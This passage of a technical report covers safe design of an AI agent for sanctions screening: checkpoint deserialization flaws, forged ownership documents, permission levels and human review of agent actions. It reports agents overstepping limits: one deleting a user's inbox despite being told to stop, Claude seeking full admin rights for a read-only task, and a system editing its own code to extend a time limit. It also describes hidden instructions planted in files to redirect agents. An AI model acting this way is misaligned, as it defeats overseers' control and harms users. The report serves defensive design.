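An attacker may also exploit the orchestration library. LangGraph saves a checkpoint by converting Python objects into stored data, and it rebuilds the objects when a run resumes. If the stored data can determine which objects the program builds, someone who controls that data may be able to run code on the firm's server. That code could read passwords or call the payment service directly, bypassing every check in the program.

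OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists four such flaws.

| Published | Where the flaw occurs | Affected versions | Version to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Loading checkpoints in JSON format (CVE-2025-64439) | `langgraph-checkpoint` before 3.0 | 3.0.0 or later |
| February 2026 | Loading cached results (GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9) | `langgraph-checkpoint` before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 or later |
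| March 2026 | Loading checkpoints in msgpack, a binary format (CVE-2026-28277) | `langgraph` 1.0.9 and earlier | Later than 1.0.9, once the team has confirmed the repair |
| June 2026 | Loading checkpoints in JSON format (CVE-2026-48775) | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.0 and earlier | Later than 4.1.0 |

OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) rates the first flaw as high severity. Developers don't need to change their own code to fix it, and `langgraph-api` 0.5 or later installs the fix automatically. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) rates the cache flaw as medium severity, and it matters only if a developer has turned caching on.

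The other two flaws are also rated medium, in OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) and *CVE-2026-48775* (2026). To exploit either one, an attacker would first need to be able to change the stored checkpoints, which is already a serious breach. GitLab's advisory database reports no known attack that used either flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) mentions no public patch for the March flaw, so its repair needs checking.

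A team that installed version 4.0.0 of the checkpoint package to fix the cache would still have the June flaw. `langgraph` and `langgraph-checkpoint` also have separate version numbers, so a recent version of one doesn't guarantee a recent version of the other. The team should check every installed package against the current advisories. Upgrades take time to test because new code can break paused runs.

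Someone who can edit the checkpoint database could change Cedar's stake from 60% to 6%, or change `approved` from false to true, without running any code, and patches can't prevent this. Only the program's own account should be able to write to the checkpoint database, and `place_hold` should look up the approval in a separate record before it acts.

### A false ownership document from a supplier

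Suppose Alder Parts GmbH sends the buyer's firm a forged agreement in which Cedar Group sells its 60% stake in Birch Holding to a private investor on 20 February 2026, nine days before the sanctions began. The file also contains a hidden instruction to mark the supplier as cleared.

If the program accepts the forged agreement, it records 20 February as the end of Cedar's ownership, and the ownership query then finds no sanctioned owner. A hold already waiting for approval would fail too. `still_controlled`, a check meant to protect suppliers from outdated information, reads the same false date just before the hold, so `place_hold` does nothing.

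| Defence | Effect on the forged sale | Effect on the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the sale against the company register | Stops it, unless the register is also wrong | Little, if a model still reads the file |
| Filtering by access rights | None, because the buyer may read the file | None |
| Separating instructions from data | None, because the sale is data | Makes it less likely to reach later steps |
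| Narrow tool permissions | None, because the system simply fails to propose a hold | Prevents the model from placing or lifting holds |
| Patched libraries | None | None |

Only the source check stops the forged sale. The firm should obtain the extract directly from the register, since a supplier could also forge a copy. Until the firm confirms the sale in the register, the program should store the agreement as an unconfirmed claim and leave Cedar's ownership relation unchanged. The same rule protects Alder Parts Ltd if a competitor sends a forged document that names Cedar as Alder's owner.

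The rule can delay clearing honest suppliers, because a real sale will not count until the register shows it, which may take weeks. It also fails if the register accepts a false filing without checking it. When a sale would clear a supplier so close to the start of sanctions, the firm could also ask the bank or notary that handled the transfer to confirm it, using contact details that did not come from the supplier.

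## Setting permissions and human review

A system that can trace Cedar Group's ownership of Alder Parts GmbH does not need the power to stop payments. Bommireddy and Bommireddy recommend deciding separately what a system may find out and what it may do. A firm can let an agent search the graph freely while forbidding it to take any final action. But even a simple lookup can be dangerous if staff treat its output as binding.

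### Levels of operating authority

The Bommireddys distinguish four levels of operating authority. At the information level, the system only reports what it found. With a recommendation, it also suggests what a person should do. With a drafted action, it prepares the complete action, such as a hold request with an account number, and a person decides whether to go ahead. With authorised execution, it acts by itself within preset limits.

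The right level for an action depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A reasonable placement for the buyer's system is:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the graph and registers | Little, if access rights apply | Nothing to undo | Authorised execution |
| Report which suppliers Cedar controls | The buyer may rely on a wrong answer | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Information |
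| Advise against renewing a contract | The firm may lose a good supplier | Yes, until the deadline passes | Recommendation |
| Write to a supplier about its owners | The letter may warn a sanctioned owner | No, once it is sent | Drafted action |
| Place a payment hold | An uninvolved supplier goes unpaid | The hold, but not all of its effects | Drafted action |
| Lift a payment hold | Money may reach a sanctioned company | No, once the payment leaves | Recommendation |

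Lifting a hold is riskier than placing one because the firm may never recover the money.

The levels can also depend on how soon a decision is needed. If a payment is due within the hour and no reviewer is available, the firm might let the program place a one-day hold without approval. Because the hold expires automatically, an innocent supplier won't stay unpaid if everyone forgets about it, but somebody has to be on duty the next day to extend the hold if it is justified.

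### The five interface contracts

The Bommireddys propose five kinds of contract for handovers within a system. For each kind, the table lists the required artefact (record), the check and the response to failure.

| Contract | Artefact | Check | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An entity or relation with its version, source passage, issuer, validity dates, extraction method and access label | Source, format, freshness and access rights | Quarantine it, keep the last valid version and review the source |
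| Retrieval | The search path, the filters, the date and the reason for stopping | Whether the search covered what the question needs | Search again within limits, ask for missing details or decline to answer |
| Reasoning | A list that links each claim to the evidence for and against it | Whether the sources support the claim and their dates agree | Revise the claim, show the conflict, decline to answer or request a review |
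| Delegation | A permission with a verified purpose, a narrow scope and an expiry time, plus a receipt | Whether the permission is as small as possible and instructions are separate from data | Refuse the action |
| Outcome | The intended use, the level of authority, the required review and a log of overrides and corrections | Whether the firm permits this use and the review is complete | Pause, pass the case to the responsible person and correct the result |

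For a payment hold on Alder Parts GmbH, the contracts could work like this:

1. **Evidence.** The register extract for Birch Holding's ownership must have a date and the GmbH's registration number. If the extract is more than 30 days old, the program fetches a new one before it uses the relation.
2. **Retrieval.** The record shows that the search began at the GmbH's registration number and ended because Cedar has no owner on file. A search that ended at its call limit fails the check.
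3. **Reasoning.** The claim that Cedar controls the GmbH links to both ownership documents and to any evidence against it, such as an unconfirmed sale.
4. **Delegation.** An approval permits one hold on one account within the next 24 hours. The payment service returns a receipt, and a hold on any other account needs its own approval.
5. **Outcome.** The log names the person responsible for the hold, and the supplier receives an address where it can contest the decision. If the hold was wrong, the log shows which payments it delayed.

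The system has to preserve the source, validity dates, access rights, uncertainty and means of correction across all five contracts. A stage that discards any of these breaks the design, even if the final answer is right. For example, a summary that changes "no owner on file" to "independent company" loses the uncertainty, even if the company is independent.

The contracts are a proposal, and nobody has measured whether they reduce errors or how much work they add. The Bommireddys illustrate them with an untested design for an assistant that answers questions about public benefits. When a check fails, the contracts usually block the action, which isn't always safe for a payment hold. If the program refuses to place a hold because an extract is out of date, the payment may go to Cedar's supplier. The buyer's system therefore also needs to alert a person before the payment date.

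### Whether a reviewer catches the mistake

The outcome contract, like the interrupt before a hold, relies on a person to catch what the program missed. People tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a hold on Alder Parts Ltd. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem the system did not flag.

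Reviewing proposed holds doesn't catch the ones the system fails to propose. If the system misses Cedar's control of the GmbH, it proposes no hold, so the reviewer has nothing to check. The firm also needs to check a sample of the suppliers that the system clears.

The strength of the bias varies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice. In another 29, the advice corrected their mistake. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. Time pressure hardly changed how often the experts switched to wrong advice, but it appeared to make their errors larger.

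*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. This is encouraging for a firm whose reviewers know its suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

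According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the relevant sentence in the register extract makes a hold easier to check, whereas a fluent paragraph about Cedar's control of "Alder Parts" could make a wrong hold more convincing.

Experiments with agents have found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. A reviewer at the buyer's firm might confirm that an account exists and has unpaid invoices without checking whose account it is.

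*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. A firm therefore can't judge its review process by its reviewers' speed or confidence.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

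Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but the figures don't show that monitoring prevents harm. People most often interrupted to add technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because a Claude model classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a developer can run the code to see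 whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for a payment hold.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. One of each tester's permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells auto mode. The testers also had none of their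 own work at risk.

Human reviewers did much better in a study by Ting Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed every action themselves, another left the decisions to an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts and differences.

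| Method | Share of unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 40% |
| A model reviews each action | 46% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 60% |

Rules did worst mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

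One possible reason the two experiments differ is that people look harder when they keep finding problems. More than a third of the actions in Ting Yan's study were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Most requests from a working sanctions system would be correct, so the buyer's reviewers are in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

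### Reviewing 200 actions a day

Suppose the buyer's system proposes 200 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The review takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full working day. If 2% of the actions are wrong, the reviewer has to find four wrong actions among the 200.

The firm could review fewer actions, either by picking them at random or by choosing those that could do the most harm. Suppose 30 of the 200 are payment holds, a wrong hold costs $5,000 and any other mistake costs $50. If every action is equally likely to be wrong, an average day has 0.6 wrong holds and 3.4 other mistakes. Without review, they cost

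0.6 · $5,000 + 3.4 · $50 = $3,170

All of these amounts are invented.

| Method | Actions reviewed | Time | Mistakes among them, on average | Share of expected cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 6 h 40 min | 4 | 100% |
| Random sample | 30 | 1 h | 0.6 | 15% |
| Selected by consequence | 30 | 1 h | 0.6 | 95% |

Selecting holds for review by consequence finds no more mistakes than a random sample of the same size, but it covers the most serious ones. It also leaves time for a more careful check, since spending five minutes on each hold would still take only two and a half hours.

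These figures count the mistakes a reviewer sees, and the reviewer will catch fewer. At the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewing everything would catch about one mistake every two days. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that participants with the best of four approval screens refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, which would catch about three of the four daily mistakes. But they also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, which would mean rejecting about 28 correct actions a day.

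A random sample of 30 actions has only a 48% chance of including any of the day's four mistakes, so it is a poor way to prevent harm, though it is useful for measuring the error rate. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would see 600 actions and, on average, 12 mistakes. If the reviewer recognised all 12, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1.2% to 3.5%.

Reviewing only the actions with serious consequences can fail if somebody misjudges an action's importance. Changing the company name on a supplier account seems minor, but it could send a later hold to the wrong supplier. The firm should also review a small random sample of the remaining 170 actions. Code should choose the important actions by type and amount rather than by the agent's statements of confidence, which are unreliable.

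### Frequent approval or monitoring

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for close supervision while an agent is working, because reviewing only the output does not reliably catch errors and nobody can list and test every sequence of actions in advance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a related problem, in which users regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished. For example, a stop button does not help if a payment takes one second. Ting Yan's results also support frequent approval, which let through the fewest unrequested actions, although the rate was still high at 40%.

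Anthropic's autonomy study, by contrast, argues that regulations requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The fall in refusals after 50 requests is good evidence against constant approval, but there is less evidence that human monitoring works better.

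Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. The comparison also tests an automatic classifier, not a person who can stop the agent.

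Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify four conditions for effective oversight: a supervisor needs to know the system's limits, observe its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. A pause button meets only some of these conditions, because the supervisor must first be able to tell that something is wrong. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

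The choice depends largely on whether a person can notice a mistake before it does harm. Monitoring suits the ownership searches, which change nothing outside the system. Approval suits the few actions that are hard to undo or that affect others. A mistaken hold is a borderline case, because the firm could lift it the next morning. But the supplier bears most of the harm and cannot stop the hold, which is a reason to require approval first.

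Since users are more willing to reject plans, the buyer could also review the plan before the search begins, approving the list of suppliers, the definition of control and the sources. This would take a few minutes and could prevent many wrong requests. Each account would still need its own check, because the plan contains no account numbers yet. The 39% rejection rate, though, may reflect differences of taste more than errors in the plans.

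### What a reviewer has to see

Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the file was made.

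The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
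| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Both detailed screens let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on links across several steps. The chain from Cedar through Birch to Alder is one such dependency, so even a good screen will not catch every mistake.

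The person who approved the wrong Alder hold saw only the name "Alder Parts". The screen below would have made the error visible. Its account and registration numbers are invented.

```text
ACTION           Hold all payments to supplier account 72
ACCOUNT HOLDER   Alder Parts Ltd, registration no. 2002
RULE             Hold only suppliers that a sanctioned company controls
EVIDENCE         Cedar Group owns 60% of Birch Holding
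                   [open annual report]
                 Birch Holding owns 100% of Alder Parts GmbH,
                 registration no. 1001
                   [open register extract]
COMBINED EFFECT  The hold would stop payments to company no. 2002.
                 The ownership evidence concerns company no. 1001.
```

The program should copy these details from the payment system and the source documents, because a model's summary could repeat the error. The approval should cover only the account shown on the screen, so the program has to ask again if the account changes.

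Code can compare registration numbers, so the reviewer's time is better spent on cases that code can't settle, such as an ownership document with no registration number or a sentence that describes a planned purchase. When a number is missing, the screen should still show the line, with the number left blank.

For the most serious actions, the firm could also ask reviewers to decide before they see the system's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. A reviewer would read the register extract and pick the supplier account, and the program would then compare that choice with the system's proposal. This takes longer, so it is more practical for 30 holds than for 200 actions.

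Reviewers also need enough time, access to the sources and the authority to refuse. Without these, as Passi and Singh warn, they may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The firm can measure how well the review works by inserting a few wrong requests that have no effect even if a reviewer approves them. It should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which requests are tests.

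### Why permissions belong outside the model

A prompt that tells a model to ask before acting is only text, and the model may fail to follow it. Ting Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Developers also reported in 2026 that frontier agents had exceeded their authorised scope. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only billing access.

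A limit is more reliable if the model cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 Sakana AI system that tried to edit its own code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long. In the buyer's system, the agent's database account should be read-only. A separate program should store the password for the payment service and accept a hold request only with a valid approval for that account. This program can also cap daily holds and offer no function for releasing payments.

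Hossain and colleagues tested a separate program that records an agent's actual calls and tracks where the contents of each file came from. It blocks any action that breaks the user's restriction, and also blocks an action if the records are too incomplete to tell. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in the researchers' own test cases. It also reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

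A second model can also check actions, as in auto mode, but auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Ting Yan's classifier, which sorts tools by their consequences, agreed with human labels on the main type of action for 90 of 100 unfamiliar tools. The buyer's system has only a few tools, so a developer can classify them by hand.

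External permissions can allow an action that is wrong. Because a hold is the right type of action, the payment program would place one on Alder Parts Ltd, the wrong account, if a person had approved it. The firm needs a check that the account matches the evidence as well as the narrow permission.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The article specifically mentions that they should remain aware of automation bias.

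Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It does not require a person to approve every action. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

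These duties do not apply yet because the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for systems that count as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, they begin in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists recruitment, credit scoring and border control among the Annex III uses, and medical devices and lifts among the Annex I products.

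Annex III does not list checking whether a sanctioned company controls a corporate supplier, so Article 14 probably does not cover the buyer's system. That could change if the firm used the system for another purpose, such as evaluating suppliers' creditworthiness. Some suppliers are individuals trading under their own names, and Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons is high-risk. The firm should get legal advice before extending the system to this use. Sanctions law applies to the firm's payments however the AI Act classifies the software.
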